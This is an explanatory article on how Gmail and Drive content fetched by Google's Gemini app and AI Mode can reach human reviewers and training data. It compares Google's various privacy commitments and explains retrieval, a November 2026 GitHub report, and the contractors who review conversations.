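# Human review of Gmail content that reaches Google's Gemini app

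## What Google said and which Gemini services it concerns

Gemini is Google's name for a family of AI models and for several products that run on them. The best known is the Gemini app, a consumer assistant for the web and phones. Users can let the app search their Gmail and Google Drive to answer questions about, for example, a flight or an unpaid bill. Google has people read a sample of the app's conversations to grade its answers and write better ones. In November 2026, the company confirmed that the text these people read can include material from users' email and files.

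The news caused an argument because Google had promised in 2023 that human reviewers would not see such content, and because many people had heard from Google that Gemini processes an inbox to complete a task and keeps nothing. That second statement is about the Gemini features inside Gmail, which are a separate product from the Gemini app. Much of the argument comes from people quoting a statement about one product as if it described the other.

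### The events of November 2026

Around 9 November, an anonymous user called thisisme6598 posted a short report on the Gemini app to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and documents. In *gemini_files*, the user described the report as documentation of "Gemini File Leaking Behavior". Its main allegation was that Gemini sends private emails and Drive files to human annotators. The evidence was thin, as the repository held one text file and no screenshots or logs, according to *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a post on a German technology blog. Still, by 10 November the report was on the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

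Without logs, outsiders could not check the author's tests of whether the app accesses mailboxes too readily. The lack of logs matters less for the claim that Google lets people read what the app has fetched, because Google publishes its policy, and the German blogger found the practice described on Google's own help pages. "Leaking" is a poor word for this practice, since a leak is unintended and Google describes human review as a regular part of running the service.

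As the story spread, it became less precise. The developer O’Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, wrote on 10 November that Google had "quietly reversed" its policy for personal accounts. Two days later, iGuRu.gr published *Google Gemini* (2026) under a Greek headline stating that human reviewers will read your emails. The site also reported that Inc., an American business magazine, had covered the change that week. The practice was already in place, and reviewers get a sample of conversations containing whatever email text the app had fetched. The Greek headline's future tense suggests that the review was about to start, and "your emails" suggests that it covers all of them.

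In late November, Google told CyberGuy, Kurt Knutsson's consumer-technology column at Fox News, that trained human reviewers may, in limited circumstances, see some of the information that the consumer Gemini app retrieves from Gmail and Drive after a user connects them. Around 27 November, Myers summarised the statement on the news aggregator NewsBreak in *Google says Gemini may surface Gmail, Drive content to human reviewers*. A year earlier, *How to stop Google AI from scanning your Gmail* (Knutsson, 2025) had covered the arrival of Gmail access in Gemini's research tool.

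Myers paraphrases the statement, so its exact wording can't be relied on, but its scope is clear enough. It does not cover an inbox that nobody has connected, or messages in a connected inbox that the app never fetched, so connecting Gmail does not by itself expose the whole mailbox to reviewers. NewsBreak's *Google Gemini may expose private emails to reviewers*, from the same days, opens by asking readers to think of everything in their inbox, from a conversation with a doctor to a bank statement. A reviewer could see either of those if the app retrieved it for an answer.

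Google had also used the qualifier about limited circumstances before, in a note it added on 16 October to its 2023 promise. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* quotes the note: data from connected apps "can also be subject to human review in limited circumstances". Google gave no figure for "limited" in that note, and the wording on its help pages, "a subset" of the data, is no more exact.

### The terms in Google's documents

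Google calls the Gemini app "Gemini Apps" in its notices because it comes in several versions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists them all: the web app, the phone apps, and Gemini inside Google Messages, Maps, Chrome, Android Auto and a few other places. Gmail is not on the list, so the Gemini button in Gmail belongs to a different product, Gemini in Gmail, for which Google has made separate commitments.

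The Connected Apps setting lets the Gemini app read from a person's other Google services. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail under "Google Workspace", a single item that also includes Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat and more. Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that Google launched in the United States in January 2026, uses data from these services to personalise Gemini's answers. Retrieval is the step in which Gemini searches a connected service and copies what it finds into the conversation.

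Keep Activity is the setting that saves Gemini chats to the user's account and lets Google use them to improve its services, including through training and human review. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a news item from a privacy community, notes that the setting is on by default for adults with personal accounts. In the second half of November, Google began replacing it with separate controls for keeping a chat history and for allowing training on it, which it announced in *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app*. McNeal (2026) reported the change on 17 November in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*. The new controls began reaching most users on 24 November, according to Webmasto's *Gemini'ye yeni gizlilik ayarı geldi*, a Turkish report. Documents from before that date use the name Keep Activity.

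A human reviewer is a Google employee or a contractor's worker who reads samples of conversations to rate answers, write better ones or check for abuse. Public debate often confuses review with training, which adjusts a model automatically on large numbers of examples without anyone having to read them. A reviewer's corrections can later become training material, but Google can also train on a conversation that no reviewer has read, or have someone read a conversation for safety reasons without training on it.

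### What Google had already disclosed

In its statement to CyberGuy, Google confirmed a practice that it had already described in its own documents and that did not begin in November. The clearest early description concerns Google Search. By April 2026, Google had stated on a help page for people who connect Gmail to Search that human reviewers would have access to a subset of their data, including excerpts from emails.

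The disclosure for the Gemini app was harder to find, because readers had to combine two passages of its privacy notice to learn that email text might reach a reviewer. In the May 2026 version, Google lists information from Connected Apps among the data it collects. Further down, it says that human reviewers look at some of the data it collects, and it asks people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Google is more direct about feedback. When someone with Keep Activity off sends feedback on an answer, Google collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including data from Connected Apps, and specially trained teams review it.

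By 10 November, Google stated explicitly on its page about Connected Apps that "a subset of Connected Apps data processed by Gemini is reviewed by human reviewers", a sentence that *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* quotes. It is uncertain when Google added it. A nearly identical sentence was on the Search page by April, so Google had adopted such wording at least seven months before the GitHub report.

O'Shei's word "quietly" is therefore partly right. As the German blogger concedes, Google hid nothing from anyone who read the help pages, but the blogger looked for an announcement of the change and found none.

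### The Gemini app and AI Mode with Gmail connected

Google's AI can access a person's email by four routes. According to Google, two of them lead to human review. The first is the consumer Gemini app with Gmail connected, which is the one CyberGuy's readers heard about.

Google says that Gemini does not train models "directly on your Gmail inbox". When answering a question, however, Gemini may draw on summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails (an inference is a conclusion the software reaches, such as that the user has a dog), and Google does train on those if Keep Activity is on. If an email is brief or particularly relevant to the question, Google says, "the summary may just be the email or file".

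With this qualification, Google's denial rules out only training a model on the mailbox as a whole. A single message can still be used for training in full if the app retrieved it to answer a request, although "we do not train on your inbox, only on summaries", taken alone, sounds like a promise that the original messages are excluded. Many of the emails people ask an assistant about, such as booking confirmations, delivery notices and bank reminders, are short.

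Human review covers the same material. Reviewers, some of whom work for contractors, see interactions together with the summaries, excerpts and inferences from the relevant emails and files. Google advises people not to connect apps that hold confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow because much of what a mailbox contains is confidential. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* makes the same complaint, arguing that an assistant with access to a mailbox is most useful for bills, doctors' letters and contracts, which are the things the warning covers.

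Google's marketing, by contrast, encourages people to use Gemini with their personal data. In November 2026, Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* announced a free update to the app for "hundreds of millions of people" in the United States, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India. The post recommends Gemini to people whose emails, files and payment cards are already with Google, on the grounds that this sensitive data need not go anywhere else. In one example, the writer asks Gemini to explain a surprise electricity bill of $389, and Gemini works through past billing statements in the writer's email. Google does not say in the post how many of the people who can get the update have connected Gmail, so "hundreds of millions" is only a rough upper limit on how many people's email reaches Gemini this way.

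The other service that allows human review is AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation instead of with a list of links. It too can draw on a connected Gmail account. In April 2026 Google offered this connection in English to adults in the United States with a personal account and a paid AI plan. Google's sentence about short emails is the same for AI Mode as for the Gemini app, except that it has "inquiry" in place of "prompt". A subset of the data goes to human reviewers, including contractors, who help to find faults, keep the service safe and improve it. In Google's example, a user asks for restaurants on a coming trip, and AI Mode may look through emails for the hotel reservation and flight itinerary, then summarise what it finds.

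As Myers reports the answer, CyberGuy's question concerned only the Gemini app. Reviewers could still see email excerpts from someone who disconnected Gmail from the app but left it connected to Search. Google also stores the conversations separately, with those from AI Mode in Search Services History and those from the app in Gemini Apps Activity. Connecting Gmail to Search gives all of what Google calls Search services access to Gmail, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and Translate.

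### Gemini in Gmail

Most of the reassuring quotations concern the third route, Gemini in Gmail, which summarises long threads and drafts replies inside the mail program. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), a statement of 7 April, promises that Google does not train its foundational AI models, including Gemini, on personal emails. It also promises that Gemini in Gmail processes only what a request needs and "doesn't hold onto that data afterward".

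ABP Live's *Gmail Users Have A New Problem* quotes Blake Barnes, Gmail's vice-president of product, comparing use of the feature to "inviting Gemini into a private room with your inbox there". He said that when the work is done, Gemini leaves the room and all information about the inbox "evaporates".

The April statement contains nothing explicit about human review. Readers can reasonably infer from the second promise that no one reviews the data later, because if Google keeps no data after the task, there is nothing left to review. That inference is weaker than an explicit statement ruling out review, which Google gave its business customers. In 2024, when Google tested Gemini in Gmail in a trial programme called Workspace Labs, it told participants that human reviewers might read, rate and annotate their data, after steps to aggregate it or to replace identifying details in content Google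 had selected. Nothing suggests that these trial terms apply to the present product, but they show that Google has allowed for human review with this feature before.

Google's first promise, made in April, was that it does not train its models on your personal emails. The sentence omits the words "in Gmail", although the post around it is about Gemini in Gmail. By that same month, Google's Search help page allowed training on excerpts from emails, and on whole emails when they were short. The two texts are consistent if the April promise covers only Gemini in Gmail, or if "train on your personal emails" means feeding the mailbox itself to a model. But a reader who had connected Gmail to Search and took the promise to cover all of Google's AI would have been mistaken.

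Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* quotes another Google help page as promising that Google does not train models outside Workspace on users' Workspace data "without permission". Users give that permission by connecting Gmail to Search or to the Gemini app.

### Work and school accounts

The fourth route depends on the kind of account. Organisations pay for Google Workspace, and their staff or pupils use Gmail, Drive and often the Gemini app under a contract between Google and the organisation. Google's consumer pages also use "Workspace" for the free Gmail and Drive of private users, but a promise to "Workspace customers" refers to organisations.

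The *Generative AI in Google Workspace Privacy Hub* (Google, 2026, version of 6 October) states that customers' content "is not human reviewed" or otherwise used to train generative AI models outside their domain (their organisation) without permission. Personal Intelligence is not available on work accounts, but the Gemini app can still search a worker's mail and files. The app can therefore do much the same thing on work and private accounts, under opposite rules about who may read the result.

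Google rules out both human review and training for these customers unless they give permission, but it supports the two prohibitions differently. For training, it cites a specific clause, the "Training Restriction" in its service terms. For human review, it makes the promise just quoted from the hub, backed by a general duty to process customer data only as the customer instructs. O'Shei's statement that data processing agreements contractually bar both is therefore close but not exact.

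Feedback is another, smaller way for Gmail content to reach Google. A worker who rates a Gemini answer inside Gmail or Docs can send Google the prompt, the output and the source material, which may include emails, as long as the boxes for sharing the prompt and output stay ticked. Google keeps feedback for up to 18 months and does not use it to train the models behind its Workspace AI services.

Which of these terms apply depends on the type of account, regardless of how sensitive an email is. The consumer terms apply to a freelance accountant who handles clients' tax letters through a personal Gmail address, while the stricter terms apply to a teacher who uses a school account to send a note about the school picnic.

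### How opposite claims about Gmail can both be true

| Route | Training | Human review | What Google keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, personal account, Gmail connected | On excerpts and summaries, sometimes whole short emails, while Keep Activity is on | Yes, of a subset | Chats with any email text in them, for 18 months by default |
| AI Mode in Search, Gmail connected | Google may train on excerpts and summaries, sometimes whole short emails | Yes, of a subset | A record in Search Services History |
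| Gemini in Gmail, personal account | None of its foundational models on personal emails | No explicit statement from April 2026 | None of the data it processed, by Google's account |
| Work or school account | None outside the organisation without permission | None outside the organisation without permission | Chats, for as long as the administrator sets |

For example, a dentist might send a patient a two-line email with the patient's name and appointment time. If the patient asks the Gemini app when the appointment is, the app finds the message and may copy all of it into the chat because it is so short. That chat can then be used for training and can be included in the sample that a reviewer reads. If the patient asks AI Mode instead, much the same applies, but to a different record. If the patient opens the message in Gmail and asks Gemini there to draft a reply, Google promises to keep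 nothing once the draft is done. If the message had gone to a work address, Google could not show it to a reviewer without permission.

The claim that "Google reads your Gmail" is true of the first two cases if "reads" means that a person may see an email the AI retrieved. It is false on every route if "reads" means that reviewers browse inboxes. In a weak sense, the claim has been true for years, because software has to process email to filter spam.

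According to Google, "Gemini forgets your inbox" is true of Gemini in Gmail on a personal account. It is false of the Gemini app, where disconnecting Gmail does not delete email text already in past chats. It is also false for work accounts, where Google keeps prompts and responses from Gemini in Gmail and Docs for at least 90 days, or indefinitely if the administrator chooses. This retention may matter to a company's lawyers, even though no Google reviewer sees the text.

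People had mixed up these routes a year earlier, in the opposite direction. In November 2025 the security company Malwarebytes reported that Gmail's "smart features" setting might let Google train AI on email, then withdrew the claim two days later. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) explains in a correction that new wording for an old setting had misled many people, including the company. Google denied the reports on X, and BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* quotes its statement: "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model."

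Malwarebytes was right to correct itself, since the smart features do not by themselves supply email for model training. But Google launched Personal Intelligence two months later, and anyone who remembered the denial as a general rule would have had good reason to dismiss the GitHub report in 2026. Google now tells people that they may need to turn on the older smart features setting to get the full benefit of connecting their mail.

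A week before that report appeared, Engadget asked whether Google feeds people's emails to Gemini and answered "both yes and no". Its article distinguished Gemini in Gmail from Gmail connected to Search and correctly described how they differ in training. It did not cover the Gemini app's own connection to Gmail, and the passages it quoted from Google's help pages discussed training but did not mention the people who may read the results.

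## How an email gets into a Gemini conversation

Once a user connects Gmail to the Gemini app, the software picks a few messages to give the AI model for each question and leaves the rest in the mailbox, because a whole mailbox is usually too big for the model to take in. The model works on its context, the text that the software supplies for each answer. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 3, the model behind the app in January 2026, could take in one million tokens at a time. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's technical paper on the feature, a user's emails and photos often exceed that limit many times over.

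### From the question to the stored chat

Google illustrates the process with the same restaurant request it uses for AI Mode, here asking for places near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't mention Gmail or give a hotel name, city or date. Users can still type "@Gmail" to name their mail as the source, as they could in earlier versions of the app, but they no longer need to. On its page about using Connected Apps, Google writes, "If an app is available, Gemini automatically uses it."

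Venkatachary writes that the system first separates general questions, which get a faster answer, from personal ones, for which the screen may show the word "Personalizing" while the app looks things up. The paper does not give the rule for telling them apart. For a personal question, the model produces a tool call, a short instruction that other software carries out, such as a search of Gmail for hotel bookings.

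For the restaurant request, the model searches recent emails for the trip and looks for past restaurant reservations as a guide to the user's tastes. The answer may also draw on the flight's arrival time, saved places, old Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history. A question about dinner can therefore bring in emails the user may not have had in mind, such as a flight itinerary and a table booking from two years ago.

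The search compares texts by meaning and does not depend on matching words. Venkatachary says that it builds on Google's work on dense retrieval, in which software turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare a query *q* with an email *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is close to 1 when the lists are similar. A question about somewhere to eat near the hotel can therefore match an email headed "Your stay is confirmed", even though they share no important words. The paper doesn't give the measure that Google uses or the score an email needs.

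The software then puts what it has found into the model's context, next to the user's question. Google calls this "context packing". The software may condense the material as well as select it, since Venkatachary describes it as identifying and synthesising pieces of information for the model's "working memory". The email, or some version of it, is now part of the conversation, and the model can use it in the same way as text the user typed.

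Gemini's answer may show little of the email content behind it. A list of four restaurants, for example, might not mention the booking that supplied the hotel's address. In Google's launch announcement, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, promised that Gemini would "try to reference or explain" the information it had used, and that users could ask for more if it did not. Such a system can try to do this but cannot guarantee it. A user who wants to know which emails went into an answer may have to rely on the model's own account, and Google warns that the model can present false information as fact.

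Finally, the chat goes into Gemini Apps Activity, which Google says "includes data from apps you connect". In its privacy notice, Google also lists "model thinking steps", the intermediate text a model produces before its answer, among the data it collects. The stored record probably contains more email text than the user saw on screen, because Google could hardly train on the excerpts behind an answer if it discarded them once the answer was finished. It is less clear whether users can see all of those excerpts on the activity page.

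People could not easily let Gemini search their Gmail without also letting Google keep a record of the conversation. On personal accounts, turning off Keep Activity also made Gmail unavailable to the Gemini app, until Google began replacing that setting in November. Woodward recommended temporary chats for conversations without personalisation, so they were a way to avoid the Gmail search altogether.

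Text that has entered a chat also stays available for the rest of it. Google has been introducing a switch that turns off Personal Intelligence for a single conversation. The switch prevents further personalisation from connected apps but does not remove an email that Gemini has already fetched. If someone uses it halfway through a chat, Google says Gemini "can still use earlier parts of that chat as context".

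### The inbox and the text taken from it

Google's assurances depend on the distinction between the inbox, meaning every message in Gmail, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that the app draws from it. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user buys tickets to a heavy metal concert and receives the receipt by email. The model may infer that the user likes heavy metal and suggest more concerts, when the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. A summary of the receipt would give the concert and the price, and an excerpt might be the line with the seat numbers. Google treats all three as separate from the inbox, although the excerpt consists of the email's own words.

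The distinction gives little protection to emails that the app fetches, because Google makes an exception: if a message is "brief or particularly relevant", "the summary may just be the email or file". A relevant file can be long. If someone asks what notice period their lease requires, the relevant file is the lease, and under Google's wording all of it could go into the conversation. The exception is also likely to apply to the messages people care about most, because a search is meant to find the emails most relevant to the question. Google says only that this happens "in some cases" and does not define "particularly relevant".

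Google explained this less fully when it launched Personal Intelligence. Woodward described buying tyres for a family minivan and needing the licence-plate number at the shop counter. Woodward asked Gemini, which found the number in a picture in Google Photos. The app also searched Gmail to identify the van's trim, the version of the model. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* merges the two searches and has Gemini looking for the plate in both Photos and Gmail. The original story is more useful here because, in Woodward's telling, the app searched Gmail for a detail about the car without the user naming Gmail.

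Woodward then used the story to reassure readers. He writes that the photos and emails are "not directly used to train the model" and are only "referenced to deliver the reply". Google trains on things like the prompts and responses, he explains, after steps to filter or obscure personal data. The post does not mention excerpts, but Venkatachary's paper, which it links to, also lists the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to answer the prompt as training data. The two accounts are compatible because Woodward wrote "directly" and gave the prompts and responses as examples. Still, someone who read only the post could easily have believed that Google used the text of an email for one reply and nothing else.

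Some personal information may reach a chat without a new search of the mailbox. In Google's November post about the updated app, the user asks Gemini to book a service for "our minivan", and the app already has the make, model and home address through Personal Intelligence. Google says it uses data from connected apps to create "personal insights" about users and the people around them. It also warns that deleting an email may take days to affect Gemini's answers, which suggests that Google keeps some material derived from emails separately from the messages, at least for a while.

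### What the GitHub author tested

The anonymous report on GitHub concerned when the app searches a mailbox and how much it brings back. According to *Der Nachtrag in Klammern*, the report's author, thisisme6598, tested the app with casual questions that mentioned neither Gmail nor Drive, and found that it searched the mailbox anyway. The author reported that sometimes nothing from the mailbox entered the conversation, sometimes a summary did, sometimes a verbatim quotation, and sometimes the whole file. The author attributed the differences to chance, which would mean that the same question can produce different results on different tries. In the one example the German blogger passes on, the author asked about an internet bill and Gemini gave the amount and date of a payment.

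Google's documents confirm much of this. They describe searches that start without the user naming an app, as in the restaurant request. They also allow for all four outcomes, since a general question needs no personal data, and Google lists summaries, excerpts and whole emails among the material that goes into answers. The documents are enough to show, without relying on the anonymous account, that an entire email can enter a chat even when the user didn't mention email.

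The documents do not confirm that the outcome varies by chance or give the frequency of each outcome. The claim about chance is plausible because a language model normally generates text by drawing each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A tool call also consists of tokens, so one attempt may lead to a search of Gmail and the next may not. The same question could also produce different results because new mail arrived between attempts, the app drew on an earlier chat, or Google changed the software.

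The GitHub report does not give the number of trials, so its results cannot support even a rough estimate of how often the app fetches an email. If the app had fetched an email in two out of five tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 20 out of 50, the range would narrow to roughly 26 to 55 per cent.

An outsider also sees only the answer, not the model's context. If an answer quotes a sentence from an email, the app has obtained that sentence, but it may also have fetched the rest of the message. If an answer contains nothing personal, the app may still have searched the mailbox and found nothing worth using. The author's four categories may therefore describe what Gemini displayed better than what it retrieved. Logs might have shown what it retrieved, but the repository contained none.

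The internet-bill example is also weak support for the complaint that the app searches mail too readily. Someone who asks about their own bill wants personal information, and email is a sensible place to look for it. The payment details could also have come from another connected source, such as Google Wallet.

Better evidence for the complaint comes from Google. Venkatachary lists "tunnel vision" among the known faults of Personal Intelligence, meaning a tendency to rely on personal details where they don't belong. If an email shows that a user is a software engineer, the model may shape its answers around that fact. A person who asks what socks to buy may get advice on running socks because they have a marathon coming up. Venkatachary does not say whether the app runs a new search of the mailbox in these cases or uses a conclusion it drew earlier.

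Google may want Gemini to draw on personal data more often, though with better judgement. Venkatachary writes that the company is moving towards products that can use personal information, with permission, as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction". If it succeeds, it will matter less which prompts set off a search, because all of them might use personal data.

No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the GitHub tests by early December. O'Shei calls the repository a "technical reproduction" and states as fact that retrieval is "autonomous and probabilistic", but the post cites only the repository and describes no new trials. The German blogger was more careful and treated the tests as a report rather than as fact. The report was popular on Hacker News, which shows that programmers found it interesting but not that they checked it.

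A proper repeat of the test would be easy. A tester could send a new account a set of emails, each containing a made-up reference number, then ask the same question in 50 fresh chats and count how often each number came back. Any number that appeared in an answer would prove that the app had retrieved at least part of that email. Its absence would prove less, for the reason given above, so the tester would also need to check whatever Google had saved in the account's activity.

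### An invented example: the clinic appointment

Suppose Ms Brandt has connected Gmail to the Gemini app on her personal account and left Keep Activity on. In early October 2026, a skin clinic sends her a three-line email that greets her by name, confirms an appointment with Dr Amari on Tuesday 20 October at 9.40, and gives the clinic's address and a patient number. The people and the clinic are invented, but the steps follow Google's descriptions.

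On the Thursday before, Ms Brandt asks the app whether she has a free morning the following week to see her sister. She is thinking of her calendar, but Gmail and Calendar are connected together, so the app can search both. Because the question is about her own plans, the model calls a tool to search for events and messages with dates in that week, and the search finds the clinic's email.

Google has a safeguard for sensitive subjects, but it may not keep emails about them out of a conversation. Woodward says that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions" about matters such as health, though it will discuss them if asked. This limits what Gemini assumes, so its search may still include emails from clinics, and it could report an existing appointment without assuming anything. Google tells users that the data it shares between Gemini and connected apps may relate to health.

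The software now has to put the email into the model's context. A useful summary would need the day, the time and the place, which make up most of the message, so the summary may just be the email itself. We can assume that all three lines go in, including Ms Brandt's name, her doctor's name and the patient number. The model then answers that Tuesday morning is taken and Wednesday looks free. It mentions an appointment at 9.40 but not the clinic.

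She might then ask how long it takes to get to the appointment. The email is still in the context, so the model can take the clinic's address from it and pass it to Google Maps. Google gives directions as an example of sharing data from connected apps with its other services, which handle that data under Google's general privacy policy. Google warns that deleting Gemini activity does not delete data that other apps have received.

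Google saves the chat in Ms Brandt's Gemini activity, including her questions, the answers and the data from Gmail. Under the default setting it stays there for 18 months, until April 2028, and during that time Google can include it in a sample for human review. After the appointment she deletes the clinic's email, and later she disconnects Gmail from the app, but neither step removes the copy from her Gemini activity. To remove it, she has to find and delete the chat, and she may not think to look for the clinic's email in a chat about a free morning.

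## What human reviewers see and do

Once Ms Brandt's chat about a free morning is in her Gemini activity, Google can pick it for human review. A reviewer would read the conversation and decide whether Gemini's answer was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. Reviewers also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models' responses. The reviewer would probably need to see the clinic's email to judge this answer.

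Human review requires a person to read the conversation, which training does not. Automated scanning also needs no reader, since software does the labeling, for example by marking a message as spam or a chat as a likely breach of the rules. In support access, an employee opens a customer's data to fix a problem the customer has, and does not need to grade an AI's answer.

A company can combine these practices. A scan may flag a chat, a reviewer may then read it, and the reviewer's improved answer may become a training example.

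### The material in front of a reviewer

As of June 2026, Google's page about Connected Apps listed what reviewers may see, including the email text that Gemini draws on, the user's prompts, Gemini's answers and "information about how our models generated those responses".

Google does not explain that last item. The "model thinking steps" Google collects would fit the description. For an answer based on Gmail, they might include the search the model ran and its notes on the results, so a reviewer could read details that never appeared in the answer. Gemini told Ms Brandt only that she had an appointment at 9.40, but its thinking steps might name the skin clinic and the doctor.

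If Gemini had told her that the appointment was at 4.40, a reviewer could have spotted the mistake only by comparing the answer with the email. Reviewers can spot other faults without the email. For example, an answer that mentions "an appointment" without saying which one is unhelpful, whatever the email contains. Google names the faults that reviewers look for but doesn't publish a scoring scale, so outsiders can't tell how often a reviewer needs the retrieved text to give a score.

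Reviewers of Gemini chats may see summaries of a user's photo library and conclusions drawn from it, but they see the photos themselves only after feedback or in cases of abuse and harm. Google makes no such exclusion for the text of emails. Review is more limited inside Google Photos. According to Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, people may review the questions users ask in Ask Photos, a tool for searching their pictures, but they review the answers only if the user sends feedback or, in rare cases, to address abuse or harm.

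Reviewers can also see email text from users who have never connected Gmail to Gemini. A user might upload a screenshot of a message or let Gemini operate an app on an Android phone. While operating the app, Gemini takes screenshots, which can include anything visible in it. Google says that trained reviewers look at these screenshots and that it uses them to improve its services if Keep Activity is on. Disconnecting Gmail does not affect these images or uploaded screenshots.

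### How a reviewer's correction can enter training

Google trains models on the excerpts and summaries that Gemini takes from emails, and the same content can also reach a model through a reviewer's correction.

In supervised fine-tuning, a common training method, engineers give a model an input *x* and the answer *y* that they would like it to produce. The input can include the user's question and any email the app retrieved. Software then adjusts the model to make the desired answer more probable, usually by reducing this quantity:

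−Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

Here *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the input and the earlier tokens of the answer. The quantity is large when the model assigns the desired answer a low probability.

The reviewer might rewrite the reply to Ms Brandt as "You're at the skin clinic at 9.40 on Tuesday, but Wednesday morning is free." The clinic's email is in the input, and the answer the model learns to produce would now include two of its details. Google would want the model to learn something general, such as naming the appointment that blocks a morning, rather than the fact that Ms Brandt has a skin complaint. But language models can memorise unusual strings from their training data, such as a patient number.

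Reviewers can also rate answers by choosing the better of two, and engineers can use many such choices to train a second model that scores answers. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the answers' scores. The main model then learns to produce answers that score well. The reviewer writes nothing new, but the scoring model may still process the email as part of the conversation.

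Google has not said which method it uses for chats that contain email. In September 2025, it told The Guardian that contractors' ratings were aggregated measurements of how well its systems worked and did not directly affect its models. This is consistent with its help pages if Google uses the ratings for measurement and the suggested answers for training. Taken alone, the statement about ratings could give the false impression that suggested answers are not used for training either.

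Google says that before it trains on personalised conversations, it reduces the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. Google makes an exception for work against abuse or harm. If these steps succeed, the patient number should never reach the model in a usable form.

### Three grounds for review

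The most common reason for human review is probably to improve the service, which includes finding faults in it. Under the terms Google published in October 2026, this reason applies to chats saved while Keep Activity is on, even if the user did nothing unusual and did not complain about an answer. Ms Brandt's question qualifies because she did not change the default setting. The reviewer may see all the material described above, though Google says it first separates the conversation from the account and reduces personal information if an outside company's workers will read it.

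Google also reviews chats for safety and abuse, and users cannot opt out of this by turning off Keep Activity or using a temporary chat. Google lists reviewing "suspicious activity and interactions that are flagged as problematic" as one example of how it enforces its terms. Software probably does much of the flagging. The app could not search Gmail while Keep Activity was off, so any email in unsaved chats would mostly be text that the user had pasted in or uploaded.

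Google reserves the right to skip the steps that protect privacy in ordinary review when it has to address abuse or harm, because it cannot suspend an abusive account without knowing whose account it is. But a flag does not prove that the user did anything wrong. Someone who asks Gemini to summarise a threatening email from a former partner could set off a filter for violent language, and a reviewer might then read the message with the victim's name still attached.

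Feedback is the only ground for human review that the user initiates. Feedback sent with Keep Activity off includes the last 24 hours of chats, so a person who reports a bad recipe in the evening might also send Google a question they asked that morning about a solicitor's letter. On Android, those chats could also contain material from Phone, Messages or WhatsApp, since the app can use those with Keep Activity off. Google says the law sometimes requires it to have people review feedback.

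Google had already made an exception for feedback in its 2024 trial of Gemini in Gmail. It promised to aggregate data or replace identifying details, but the promise did not cover content that users supplied as part of feedback.

#### The sentence about the Gmail inbox

In June 2026, Google stated on its Connected Apps page that reviewers "may also review some of your Gmail inbox" if a user had submitted feedback or Google needed to address abuse or harm. This is an exception to the general rule that reviewers see only what Gemini has fetched or the user has supplied.

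Google's reference to "some of your Gmail inbox" could be a narrow exception. The same sentence covers photos, which reviewers otherwise see only as summaries, so its purpose may be to let them look at originals. For email, that would mean opening the full message behind an excerpt, perhaps to check whether Gemini had misquoted it. But the phrase could equally include messages that Gemini never retrieved, and the sentence sets no limit. So people who say that reviewers can never look into a mailbox are claiming more than Google did in June.

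The sentence may no longer apply. Google revised the page between June and November, adding Google Wallet to the list of Google services that people can connect. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* quotes the passage on human review as it stood on 10 November and mentions the exception for abuse, but not the inbox. A critic of Google would have had good reason to quote such a line, so its absence from the post is mild evidence that Google had removed it. The corresponding passage for AI Mode, which Google had published by April, did not contain the sentence either, although much of the other wording was identical.

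### Who does the work

Press reports contain a fair amount of information about the people who grade Gemini's answers, but less about who reads email. Most of the reporting predates Google's launch of Personal Intelligence in January 2026, and contractors who rate answers may be working on prompts written for that purpose rather than real users' chats.

Google was already outsourcing this work by July 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. That month, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that thousands of contract workers were reviewing Bard's answers at high speed, some for as little as $14 an hour. Bloomberg had interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture, two of the companies involved.

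Later reports focus on GlobalLogic, another contractor. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor spoke to half a dozen of its former workers, including Dr Harbin, a prompt engineer on Gemini. Harbin compared the job to marking errors in a paper that a high-school pupil had plagiarised from the internet, and said, "There's a lot to correct." The former workers felt the company had not treated them as respected professionals.

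Android Authority, summarising a TechCrunch report, later asked whether GlobalLogic's reviewers knew enough about the subjects they were judging. Google defended the work, saying that many factors shape the feedback it wants. Reviewers need expertise to judge only some answers based on email. Anyone can check an appointment time against the clinic's message, but a reviewer without medical knowledge could not tell whether Gemini had explained a blood test correctly, even after reading the doctor's letter.

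The best available figure for the size of the workforce is an outside estimate, reported by The Nation (2025), that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. Wait made the estimate after working with GlobalLogic raters who had asked for help. It covers various Google projects, so it is not a count of the people who read Gemini chats, and it excludes Google's own employees. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine.

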